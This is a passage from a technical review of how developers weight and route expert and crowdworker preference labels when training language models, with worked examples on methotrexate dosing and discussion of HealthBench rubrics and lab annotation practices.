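| Mistral 7B, DeepSeek | 30.2 / 27.1 | 32.9 / 30.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, DeepSeek | 36.3 / 38.5 | 40.4 / 42.7 |

Gains of 2.4 to 5.1 points under two judges are more consistent than RGPO's. The ablations are less informative about annotators, because they used UltraFeedback data with no annotator identities and treated all labels as coming from one person. In these ablations, the chosen settings raised Mistral's length-controlled score from 28.5 to 35.5. Starting reliability at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead gave only 30.9 to 31.4. Updating reliability ten or a hundred times more slowly brought the raw score slightly below plain DPO's. The seven-point gain probably overstates the method's benefit, because these scores come from the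 same benchmark as the main results.

RE-PO is good at finding some labelling errors. One prompt asked for only a category number, but the label favoured a response that gave the number and then rambled through a series of invented problems. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 4 per cent that this label was correct.

An expert who contradicts the model can look the same as an annotator who made a mistake. Suppose the model gives the weekly methotrexate answer a probability of 5 per cent when it reaches the pharmacist's label. With reliability at 0.9, $w$ is 0.32. The push on the model is proportional to $w-p$, which is 0.27, compared with 0.95 in ordinary DPO. At a probability of 1 per cent, the figures are 0.07 and 0.99. If the method recalculates $w$ at every step, the push becomes very weak where the model most needs correcting, but it still points towards the label as long as the annotator's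 reliability is above one half. This contradicts the paper's description of low-confidence labels as reversing the direction of training.

The pharmacist's estimated reliability also falls. For example, the model might give the pharmacist's choice a probability of 90 per cent on 80 comparisons and 5 per cent on 20 others, where the pharmacist is right and the model is wrong. If those probabilities stayed fixed, the pharmacist's estimated reliability would settle at 0.82, while that of a crowdworker who made the model's choice on all 100 would approach 1. The pharmacist's labels would then count for less on other subjects too.

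The loss determines which of the model's errors the pharmacist's labels have to correct. DPO compares the model with its reference copy, so $p$ starts at one half for every comparison and then reflects the labels the model has trained on so far. If crowdworkers supply most of the labels, the model may learn their shared errors before the experts' labels can correct them. CPO, another loss in the tests, has no reference copy, so the starting model's own errors affect $p$ from the first step.

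*RE-PO* proves that its estimates converge to annotators' true reliability, but the proof assumes a perfectly calibrated model. The paper acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust wrong labels, but says this did not happen in its experiments. It cites stable reliability estimates across a range of settings, and a separate test in which the estimates closely followed the amount of random noise added to the labels. However, random noise is easier to detect than a mistake that many annotators share. On MultiPref, most of the 227 annotators ended with reliabilities near 1, far above RGPO's average of 0.646 for the same people. Neither method's estimates should be used to decide whether to dismiss an expert, such as a pharmacist.

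### Success according to a general-chat judge

The evidence for both methods is that language models rated the resulting answers to general prompts higher. No pharmacist or other expert checked whether those answers were correct. That is a serious gap for a developer who wants expert labels to improve accuracy, because a judge that misses the wrong dose will score a model higher for learning the crowdworkers' preference. In Szymanski and colleagues' comparisons in dietetics and mental health, the model judge agreed with lay users more often than with specialists.

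Model judges also usually pick a winner when people disagree. Zhang and colleagues ran the Arena-Hard judging prompt on MultiPref, and the judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of comparisons where annotators disagreed, almost the same as the 73.1 per cent where they agreed. A benchmark that uses such a judge gives a model little credit for reflecting a real division of opinion.

MultiPref could support a better test because it records which labels came from experts. A developer could hold out the expert labels on medical prompts, have a panel decide the final labels, and measure how often each trained model ranks the correct answer higher. The test should include plain DPO, DPO with a fixed extra weight on experts, crowd-then-expert training, RGPO and RE-PO. It should also report separate results for the response pairs on which experts outperformed the crowd, because a method can improve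 its average while learning to ignore the experts.

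## Choosing who labels which comparison

Changing the loss only makes better use of existing labels. A developer with money left to spend can also choose who labels the next comparison. Experts charge more than crowdworkers, so the right choice depends on how much each label adds for its price.

### What a label is worth

Suppose an expert label costs 20 dollars and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a crowd label costs 2 dollars and is right 65 per cent of the time. (The prices are invented.) If each answer is equally likely to be the better one beforehand, a label with reliability $p$ carries

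$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. One bit settles the question, and a coin toss carries none. The expert's label carries 0.53 bits and the crowdworker's 0.066, so a bit costs about 38 dollars from the expert and 30 from the crowd.

That small advantage for the crowd depends on how the developer spreads the labels.

| What 20 dollars buys | Bits | Dollars per bit |
|---|---|---|
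| One expert label | 0.53 | 38 |
| Ten crowd labels on ten different comparisons | 0.66 | 30 |
| Majority of ten crowd labels on one comparison, independent errors | 0.34 | 59 |
| The same, with an error that crowdworkers share on 20% of comparisons | 0.25 | 78 |

Ten votes on one comparison partly repeat each other. The shared error caps the majority's accuracy at 80 per cent, so the majority's choice can never provide more than 0.28 bits. Using the exact vote count instead of just the winner raises the third figure to 0.47 bits, which is still less than the expert provides. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) describes the same problem in panels of language models that judge responses, where the size of a panel can greatly overstate how much information it provides when the models' errors are correlated.

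The cost per bit also depends on the subject. Crowdworkers who are right 65 per cent of the time overall might be right on 80 per cent of general questions and 50 per cent of medication questions. A bit from them would then cost about 7 dollars on general questions, a fifth of the expert's price, but their labels on medication questions would carry no information.

### Matching questions to specialists

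Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this kind of matching with four simulated specialists, who compared clips of a simulated robot. Each specialist judged clips reliably within their own speciality and more randomly outside it. For each question, the algorithm picked a specialist at random in one condition and the specialist with the most expertise on that question in the other. Choosing the best specialist raised the average final reward from 259 to 890 when the robot was learning to walk, and from 396 to 756 when it was learning to balance a pole on a cart.

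The walking result is convincing, but the balancing result is less certain because each condition had only five runs and the rewards had standard deviations of more than 330. The algorithm also knew each specialist's true expertise, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge is impossible with real people. A developer who has to estimate expertise from reference comparisons will send some questions to the wrong person and gain less.

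Some comparisons fell outside everyone's speciality. Choosing pairs of similar clips made these rarer, and the walking reward rose further, to 950. But the balancing reward fell to 580, possibly because very similar clips give the reward model little information. A mixed rule, which also favoured pairs for which several copies of the reward model made different predictions, gave rewards of 939 for walking and 794 for balancing. A similar problem could arise with text. If two responses differ in both a drug dose and a piece of code, neither a pharmacist nor a programmer can judge the whole comparison, so the developer would do better to build pairs that differ in only one of them.

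### When a less accurate annotator tells you more

An annotator who sometimes makes errors can be more informative than a more reliable one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) showed that occasional errors can reveal how close two options are.

Suppose two replies both give the correct weekly schedule for methotrexate, but only one includes an explanation. By the reward model's current estimates, the explained reply is certainly better, and the difference in score is equally likely to be 0.2 or 2. An annotator who never makes mistakes picks the explained reply in both cases, so the label gives no information about the size of the difference. An annotator with a rationality parameter of 1 picks it 55 per cent of the time if the difference is 0.2 and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2. The probability that the difference is 0.2 therefore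 rises from 50 to 79 per cent if this annotator picks the terse reply, and falls to 38 per cent if they pick the explained one.

The size of the difference matters because a reward model has to weigh qualities against each other. For example, deciding how much extra length an explanation justifies requires knowing how much the explanation helps, not just that it helps.

Barnett and colleagues tested the idea on restaurant recommendations, with 21 simulated annotators whose rationality parameters ranged from 0 to 4. For each question, their algorithm chose the annotator whose answer would, in expectation, most improve its reward estimate. Over 100 questions, the algorithm did better than choosing at random or always asking the most rational annotator. It started with highly rational annotators, whose answers quickly showed which features people liked, and later moved to noisier ones, who helped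 it learn how much each feature mattered.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that every annotator's rationality is fixed and known to the algorithm, that all annotators want the same thing, and that their errors become rarer as the difference in quality grows. A crowdworker who believes that people take methotrexate daily breaks the last assumption by picking the wrong answer even though the difference is enormous. The algorithm would then rate the two answers as close, or the daily one as better. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out systematic bias. A simpler way to measure the difference is to ask the pharmacist whether the better answer is slightly or much better.

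Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, allowed each annotator's rationality to vary by topic, and chose the comparison and the annotator together. For a given comparison, the information that a label adds about the reward is proportional to

$$\alpha^2 P(1-P)$$

where $\alpha$ is the annotator's rationality on that topic and $P$ is the probability that they pick the first response. Consider a pharmacist with a rationality parameter of 2.20 and a crowdworker with one of 0.62. If the scores differ by 1, the pharmacist's label adds five times as much information as the crowdworker's. If they differ by 3, the pharmacist's choice is almost certain in advance, and the crowdworker's label adds nearly seven times as much as the pharmacist's. The method ignores price. At ten times the price, the pharmacist would be the worse buy even when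 the scores differ by 1.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating. They sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and capped the number of labels at 5,000. Each resulting reward model picked the best of two to four responses to each question. The table shows the average human rating of the responses it picked when the algorithm chose labels in batches of two different sizes.

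| What the algorithm chose | 50 at a time | 100 at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison and annotator | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Annotator only | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparison only | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Neither (random) | 68.7 | 69.3 |

Choosing both the comparisons and the annotators worked best, but it beat random choice by at most about one point. Choosing only the comparisons did slightly worse than random. The groups were clusters of annotators, not experts and crowdworkers, so the gain from routing comparisons between pharmacists and the public could be quite different.

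The paper also advises against having only lawyers judge legal answers, but its theorem does not really support that advice. The theorem shows that a noisier annotator can be more informative about the same underlying reward, not that non-lawyers notice things lawyers miss.

### Deciding whether to ask anyone

None of these methods accounts for what an annotator charges. Active teacher selection, which Freedman and colleagues developed, gives each annotator a price. At each step the system either acts on its current estimates, earning a reward it cannot observe, or pays an annotator to compare two items. It plans several steps ahead by simulating the possible answers and what it would do after each one. Paying for a comparison is worthwhile only if the answer could improve later decisions by more than the annotator's price.

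In one simulation, the system recommended conferences to a student and could ask three professors which types of paper were more relevant. One professor answered at random, one was barely better than random, and one was almost always right. Asking took a day, during which the student read nothing. Over 1,000 steps, active selection earned more reward than methods that collected answers for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then stopped, and it learned the relevance scores more accurately. When the system could choose when to ask but not whom, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

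The comparison with the fixed schedules is somewhat unfair, because they always relied on the middle professor. In the paper's worked example, that professor would prefer the most relevant type of paper to the least relevant only 52 per cent of the time. Even so, two of the three schedules found the best conference about as often as active selection did.

A second simulation used medical tests as annotators in a COVID-19 vaccine trial. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory test $62. Active selection identified the best vaccine with few tests. A baseline that never tested anyone earned slightly more reward during the trial, but it never identified the best vaccine. Developers who never pay for expert labels face the same risk, because they see the savings immediately but may not notice the errors until later.

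The planner works with small tables of possible rewards, so a developer could not apply it directly to a language model. Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of rationality may correlate with education, seniority or cultural background, in which case the system would rarely ask some groups. They suggest checking the estimates for this bias and constraining how the system distributes its questions.

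### Simple rules for routing

A developer with thousands of comparisons to label needs a rule that is quick to apply for deciding which ones go to experts. The main options are to choose comparisons by topic, or to choose those where crowdworkers disagree, where the reward model's prediction is uncertain, or where a mistake would do a lot of harm.

Suppose three crowdworkers label each of 1,000 comparisons, and the developer can afford 200 expert labels. Medication is the subject of 200 comparisons, and 60 of those contain a hidden dose error. As in the pilot example, each crowdworker is right on 10 per cent of the comparisons with a hidden error and 90 per cent of the rest. The majority label is then wrong on about 85 comparisons, of which about 58 contain a dose error.

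| How the developer uses 200 expert labels | Wrong majorities the expert sees | Of these, dose errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 17 | 12 |
| Comparisons on which crowdworkers disagree | 30 | 11 |
| Comparisons about medication | 62 | 58 |

Sending comparisons to an expert when the crowdworkers disagree finds more mistakes than choosing comparisons at random, because it catches mistakes that the crowdworkers make independently. It does not help with the dose errors, because the crowdworkers split on 27 per cent of comparisons whether or not there is a dose error. On the other 73 per cent of comparisons with a dose error, all three pick the wrong answer, so this rule would never send those to an expert, however large the budget.

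It can even do worse than random choice. In the earlier example with a shared error on 20 per cent of comparisons, votes of three split 37 per cent of the time, but those splits include only 25 per cent of the wrong majorities. Many disagreements are also about length or format, as the MultiPref data showed, so the developer would be paying a pharmacist for judgements that depend on taste.

Routing by topic works well in the example because the developer already knows that crowdworkers are weak on medication. A pilot can reveal such weaknesses. Software can also sort prompts by topic before anyone labels them, so the developer doesn't need three crowd labels per comparison to see whether people disagree. But routing by topic misses a wrong dose in an answer about packing for a holiday. It also sends the expert 140 medication comparisons with no hidden error, on which the crowd's majority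 is right 97 per cent of the time.

One way to set the limit is to estimate the damage a wrong label would do. At the prices above, using an expert instead of a crowdworker costs 18 dollars more and lowers the chance of a wrong label from 35 to 10 per cent. That is worthwhile if a wrong label does more than 18/0.25 = 72 dollars of damage. Nobody can price this damage precisely, but it is clearly above 72 dollars when the label favours a response that recommends a fatal dose, and below it when the label favours a slightly dull poem.

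### Sending experts the hard cases

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find the comparisons that most needed a human label. Their cheap first annotator was the language model GPT-4o, but a developer could use crowdworkers instead and send the hard cases to experts.

GPT-4o first labelled all the comparisons, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They then sorted the comparisons by margin, which is the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o chose minus its score for the one it rejected. They trusted GPT-4o's label when the margin was large and reversed it without human review when the margin was strongly negative. Human annotators labelled comparisons with low or moderately negative margins. For the next round, the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels they trusted and several copies of each human label, leaving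 out many of the doubtful labels.

They used two older public datasets, HH-RLHF for chat and TL;DR for summaries, and measured how often the reward model agreed with the human labels on held-out comparisons. GPT-4o alone agreed 74.7 per cent of the time on HH-RLHF and 78.8 per cent on TL;DR. Agreement rose to 89.6 per cent on HH-RLHF with human labels for 6 per cent of the data, and to 88.0 per cent on TL;DR with human labels for 7 per cent. They then trained language models with DPO and used another language model to compare responses from before and after this training.

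| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus randomly chosen human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for everything | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beat full human labelling, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the removal of noisy labels. However, the comparison with random choice exaggerates the benefit of routing, because the random human labels went into the DPO data alongside GPT-4o's without copying or filtering. When the researchers kept the targeting but dropped the copying and filtering, agreement on HH-RLHF rose only from 75.0 to 75.8 per cent in five rounds, compared with 87.7 per cent for the full method. A fairer test would use the same copying and filtering with randomly chosen human labels.

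The method is also poor at catching errors that many crowdworkers share. If most crowdworkers prefer daily methotrexate, a reward model trained on their labels will score the daily answer well above the weekly one, and the developer will trust that label. If one crowdworker correctly chose the weekly answer, the margin may be negative enough for the method to reverse that label automatically. Xu and colleagues ask people to check some of the confident labels, but these checks cover less than 0.1 per cent of the data. They would reveal an annotator who had misunderstood the whole task, but would probably miss one who was wrong about a few drugs.

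Evidence on choosing comparisons by a model's uncertainty is mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one such method on models with up to 7 billion parameters as they trained on new comparisons of their own responses. The method improved win rates little or not at all over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was preventing occasional collapses in one small model's general ability.

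By contrast, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of ordinary training on 200,000. They updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 prompts, and used the reward model's estimated uncertainty to choose which responses to compare.

The two studies tested different rules. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the model's output was uncertain, but picked the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. Asghari and colleagues modelled uncertainty about the reward directly and also changed other parts of training, so better selection accounts for only some of their tenfold gain. Their labels came from a single large reward model simulating human choices, not from a crowd that might share a mistaken belief.

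### Predicting where the crowd is wrong

A developer can train a classifier to predict where crowdworkers and experts would give different labels, instead of looking for comparisons where the crowd or the reward model is unsure. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) analysed this approach using the example of a physician whose labels are expensive and a medical resident whose labels are cheap but sometimes wrong. The resident labels an image when the classifier predicts that the two would agree, and the physician labels it otherwise.

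If the classifier predicts a difference where there is none, the developer wastes one physician label, but if it misses a real difference, the resident's wrong label enters the training data. Zhang and Chaudhuri showed that an ordinary classifier can therefore bias the final result in a way that more data does not correct. Their version sets a strict limit on missed differences and sends the physician as few images as that limit allows.

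Both people label the same random sample of images to train the classifier. The sample comes only from images on which the remaining candidate models disagree, because labels for other images would not change the final model. A developer could similarly ask a pharmacist and crowdworkers to label a random sample of comparisons for medication prompts, then train a classifier to recognise comparisons on which they differ.

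The saving depends on the resident agreeing with the physician on a reasonable share of the images near the boundary between diagnoses. If the resident is mostly wrong there, the algorithm queries the physician almost as often as it would have without the resident. The method also assumes that a classifier can predict where their labels differ while missing very few of those cases. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes the need for an accurate difference classifier and for knowing the cheap annotator's accuracy in advance. All of this work treats the expert as correct, so it suits judgments about doses much better than judgments about tone.

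### Random audits

Every targeted rule misses some comparisons that experts should label, and the developer cannot find them by looking only at the comparisons the rule selects. The developer therefore needs to send experts some comparisons at random, including ones on which the crowd is unanimous and the reward model is confident.

In the example of 1,000 comparisons, the three crowdworkers agree unanimously on 730 and are wrong on about 45 of those. A random audit of 50 unanimous comparisons costs 1,000 dollars. It includes three of these errors on average and has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one. An expert who is right 90 per cent of the time would object to about seven of the 50 labels, but only about three of those objections would be correct, so the developer should send them to a second expert before concluding anything about the crowd.

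An audit can also estimate how often the crowd is wrong overall, as long as the developer records each comparison's chance of going to an expert. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) describes the general method: collect more labels where a model is uncertain, then reweight them to remove the bias. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,e_i$$

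where $\pi_i$ is the probability of sending comparison $i$ to an expert, $\xi_i$ is 1 if the developer sent it and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is 1 if the crowd's label was wrong.

Suppose experts check all 270 split votes and a random tenth of the 730 unanimous ones. If their final verdicts are correct, they will find about 40 wrong majorities among the split votes and about four among the 73 unanimous votes. Each of those four counts as ten, so the estimated error rate is (40 + 40)/1,000, or 8 per cent, close to the true figure of 8.5. The raw error rate among the checked comparisons is 13 per cent, which is too high. Counting only the errors in split votes gives 4 per cent of all comparisons, which misses about half the errors.

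The estimate becomes unstable if the random share is too small. With a one-in-a-hundred audit, a single unanimous error would count as a hundred and add ten percentage points to the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem when estimating a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data. They trained a predictive model on a small dataset, so its uncertainty estimates were poor. Collecting answers mainly where the model's estimated uncertainty was high gave worse estimates of the approval rate than choosing people at random.

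Their solution mixes the targeted rule with random choice:

$$\pi^{(\rho)}=(1-\rho)\,\pi_{\text{targeted}}+\rho\,\pi_{\text{random}}$$

The method sets $\rho$ by estimating which mixture gives the least variable result, allowing for error in that estimate. It did better than either rule alone on the survey data. A developer with a new routing rule has little evidence that its uncertainty scores are reliable, so they should start with a large random share.

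### When experts see only the hard comparisons

Routing breaks the pilot's rule that both groups judge the same comparisons. If experts see only the hard ones, their labels and the crowd's come from different distributions.

Suppose a pharmacist is right on 95 per cent of easy comparisons and 75 per cent of hard ones, while a crowdworker is right on 90 and 55 per cent. The pharmacist is better at both, but if the developer sends every hard comparison to the pharmacist and every easy one to the crowdworker, their measured accuracies will be 75 and 90 per cent respectively. Their log-odds weights would then be 1.10 and 2.20, so the crowdworker's vote would count twice as much as the pharmacist's.

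Similar problems can affect the reward model. If pharmacists label all the medication prompts and prefer short answers, the model may learn that medical answers should be short. The data offer no way to separate the pharmacists' taste from a real need for brevity in medicine, because no crowdworker labelled those prompts. Having crowdworkers judge tone on some medication prompts would help distinguish the two.

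Targeted selection also gives hard comparisons too much influence in the training data. Beygelzimer (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, corrected for this by weighting each label in the loss. The usual weight is one divided by the label's probability of selection, so a comparison with a 10 per cent chance of selection counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be included. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that these weights add variance. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that leaving the bias in place can help when a large neural network trains on relatively little data.

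A developer can try both versions for training and compare them on a separate reference set. Measuring reliability requires the correction, which works only if every comparison had some chance of going to each group. The simplest safeguard is to repeat the pilot whenever the routing rule or the model changes, by mixing a few hundred randomly chosen comparisons into both groups' ordinary work.

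## What laboratories report doing

The procedures developers publish for collecting preference labels are usually much simpler than a reliability-weighted loss or an adaptive routing rule. The table covers OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues), Anthropic's early assistant (Bai and colleagues), and two Nvidia datasets described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

| Project | Annotators | How the developer chose them | Labels per comparison | What happened to disagreement |
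|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors | Screening test, including agreement with researchers | Mostly one | Mostly went unseen |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | Mechanical Turk and Upwork workers | Spot checks of their writing | One | Mostly went unseen |
| HelpSteer2-Preference, 2024 | One general pool | No subject requirement | 3 to 5 | Nvidia removed outlying labels and divided pairs |
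| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | Over 6,400 people, some of them specialists | Degree, programming job or fluency, depending on the subject | 3 to 5 | Same as HelpSteer2 |

None of the four gave an expert's vote more weight than a crowdworker's on the same comparison.

### Screening for agreement or for writing

Screening did not obviously make OpenAI's contractors more consistent with one another. Those who passed the screening test agreed 72.6 per cent of the time, while a second group, hired without a test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The two groups may have judged different comparisons, so the difference doesn't show that screening lowered agreement.

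The instructions were probably a bigger problem. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness over other goals when labeling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. They wrote that they really cared about the evaluation criteria. A contractor could therefore follow the training instructions and still produce labels that didn't match those criteria.

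Anthropic began with the roughly 20 Mechanical Turk workers who had supplied about 80 per cent of its early data, and kept those whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and they found writing easier to check than labels. They later found that crowdworkers agreed with researchers 63 per cent of the time, which gives that guess little support, though the researchers' labels were not fully reliable.

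The worker who wrote each message also chose between the two replies. Lambert asks whether one person should do both, because someone who has stated an opinion in a prompt may prefer the reply that agrees with it. For the same reason, a patient who believes that methotrexate is a daily tablet, and says so in the prompt, would be a poor judge of the two replies.

### Several labels and a filter

For HelpSteer3, Nvidia collected several labels on each pair of responses and sent pairs on some subjects to specialists. The published dataset has 40,476 pairs: 18,638 general, 8,857 about code, 8,063 in languages other than English and 4,918 about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Annotators needed a relevant degree for the STEM pairs, software engineering experience for code and fluency for the other languages. The vendors Scale AI and Translated managed the work. Annotators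 had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. They could search the internet to check facts but couldn't use a language model.

This approach routes pairs by topic, so experts and crowdworkers rarely label the same pair, and the question of how to weight one group against the other rarely arises. All retained labels for a pair count equally.

Each annotator chose one of six scores, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They could also declare both responses invalid, in which case Nvidia dropped the pair. For each remaining pair, Nvidia kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Otherwise, it averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Pairs that rounded to zero stayed in the dataset, but Nvidia did not train its reward models on them.

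Suppose five people from a mixed pool judge the methotrexate pair, with the daily answer shown second. Three crowdworkers score it 2, 2 and 1, and two pharmacists each score it −3. The three closest scores are the crowdworkers', which average 1.67 and round to 2, so the final label favours the daily answer and the pharmacists' scores don't affect it. If only two of the crowdworkers and one pharmacist had judged the pair, their scores would be too far apart and Nvidia would drop it. Extra votes can therefore cause a pair that would have been dropped to be kept with a strong preference for the wrong answer. Specialist pools make this less likely, but a medication question in the general subset could still be mislabelled this way.

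The filter also makes the reported agreement hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the final dataset and credit it to recruitment, quality control and filtering. Filtering alone could produce a figure almost that high. If three people chose among the six scores at random, they would land within two points of one another 28 per cent of the time, and their labels on those pairs alone would have a weighted kappa of about 0.8. The published figure for HelpSteer2 is 0.878, but Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 using the individual annotators' helpfulness ratings. The two calculations used different kinds of label, but filtering probably explains much of the gap.

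Reward models trained on these labels scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, two tests of whether a model can pick the better response. Wang and colleagues report that this was about ten percentage points better than earlier reward models. These overall scores don't show how much the specialists contributed. After filtering, agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was almost the same for science pairs (0.894) as for general pairs (0.896).

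Strength of preference varied between vendors. Scale AI's annotators mostly chose scores near −2 or 2, while labels from Translated clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier. A developer who weights pairs by strength of preference could give one vendor's labels more influence than the other's without good reason.

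Each annotator's reliability would be difficult to estimate from this dataset. The published pairs have 3 to 5 labels each, and there were more than 6,400 annotators, so the average annotator supplied at most about 32 of these labels. With 32 labels, a 95 per cent interval for a person's accuracy is roughly 25 to 30 percentage points wide, so group averages would be more useful than individual scores.

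### From votes to written criteria

In HelpSteer3, a specialist's judgment applies to one pair of responses. Developers increasingly ask experts for rubrics, which can be reused to grade any response to a given prompt.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example. It contains 5,000 health conversations, most of them generated by models, and 262 physicians worked on it. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with a similar design, the physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. In two examples from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a response earns seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

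A language model, GPT-4.1, marks which criteria a response meets. The score is the total points for those criteria divided by the maximum possible.

In September 2026, Agnoli's team sent 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google and used the physicians' rubrics to grade the AI-written summaries that appeared above the search results. No physician had to read the summaries, because the physicians had already written down what to look for. The summaries earned 38.2 per cent of the available points. Where a physician had anticipated a particular inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 per cent of the summaries contained it. But a rubric penalizes only the mistakes its author foresaw, so a dangerous claim that nobody had anticipated would not have lowered a summary's score.

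### Do physicians agree on whether a response meets a criterion?

OpenAI checked its grader on 34 general criteria that several physicians had validated, a subset that *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) calls HealthBench Consensus. The check did not directly measure agreement on the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations.

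*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 of the physicians made on these criteria. Usually two physicians judged whether a response met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Because the physicians marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, they would often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, is a little under 0.4.

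The usual measure of the grader's accuracy here is macro F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", F1 combines the share of those verdicts that are correct with the share of true cases the grader finds, and macro F1 averages the two scores. A grader that marked everything as met would score about 0.44, despite being right 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1. On a sample of 3,000 judgments, Agnoli and colleagues got 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians scored against one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with a different grader, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

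The model graders therefore match a physician about as well as another physician does. That is enough to replace a single physician on these criteria, but it is a fairly low standard, and agreement doesn't reveal errors that the graders share with the physicians.

Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* compared its own scores for the model gpt-oss-120b with those OpenAI had published. The new grader's scores were 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria but higher on the full benchmark, so no single correction would make the two sets of scores comparable.

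Weighting the physicians differently would probably not help much. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4 per cent of the variance in the judgments to some physicians being stricter than others. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians were no more likely to agree on cases in their own speciality, but the researchers had to infer specialities from the cases each physician had judged, so they could have missed a real effect.

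When a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high as for prompts with no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding a patient's age or kidney function to a prompt may therefore increase agreement more than adding a third physician, although missing information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement.

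### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), it has 525 cases based on clinicians' questions, each with its own physician-written rubric, and its scoring corrects for length. Physicians also wrote the conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians looking for weaknesses in models, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

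Physicians who answered the same questions, with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7. A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0. As The Decoder points out, OpenAI built the test and entered its own model. The physicians scored low even though other physicians wrote the criteria. This may be because a doctor answering a colleague leaves out details that a doctor writing a rubric would list, and each omission lowers the score. Before training a model on such a rubric, a developer should check whether physicians prefer the higher-scoring responses.

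OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a comparison of roughly that kind, using patients' questions. A panel of physicians compared answers from models and from other physicians, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher. This suggests that the high rubric scores aren't due only to how physicians write criteria, though the comparison comes from the same company and used a different model and different questions.

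### Turning a rubric into a reward

In training, the rubric can take the place of the reward model. The language model writes a response, a grader checks each criterion, and the points become the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that keeps the reward between 0 and 1:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

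Here $w_k$ is the number of points for criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A response earns credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding negative ones.

A pharmacist might write the following rubric for the methotrexate question. (The criteria and points are invented.)

| Criterion | Points | Daily answer | Weekly answer |
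|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the schedule as once a week | 7 | No | Yes |
| Tells the patient to take the drug every day | −10 | Yes | No |
| Names side effects that need urgent care | 6 | No | No |
| Tells the patient to ask a pharmacist if unsure | 4 | No | Yes |
| Explains what the drug does | 3 | Yes | No |
| Has a warm tone | 2 | Yes | No |

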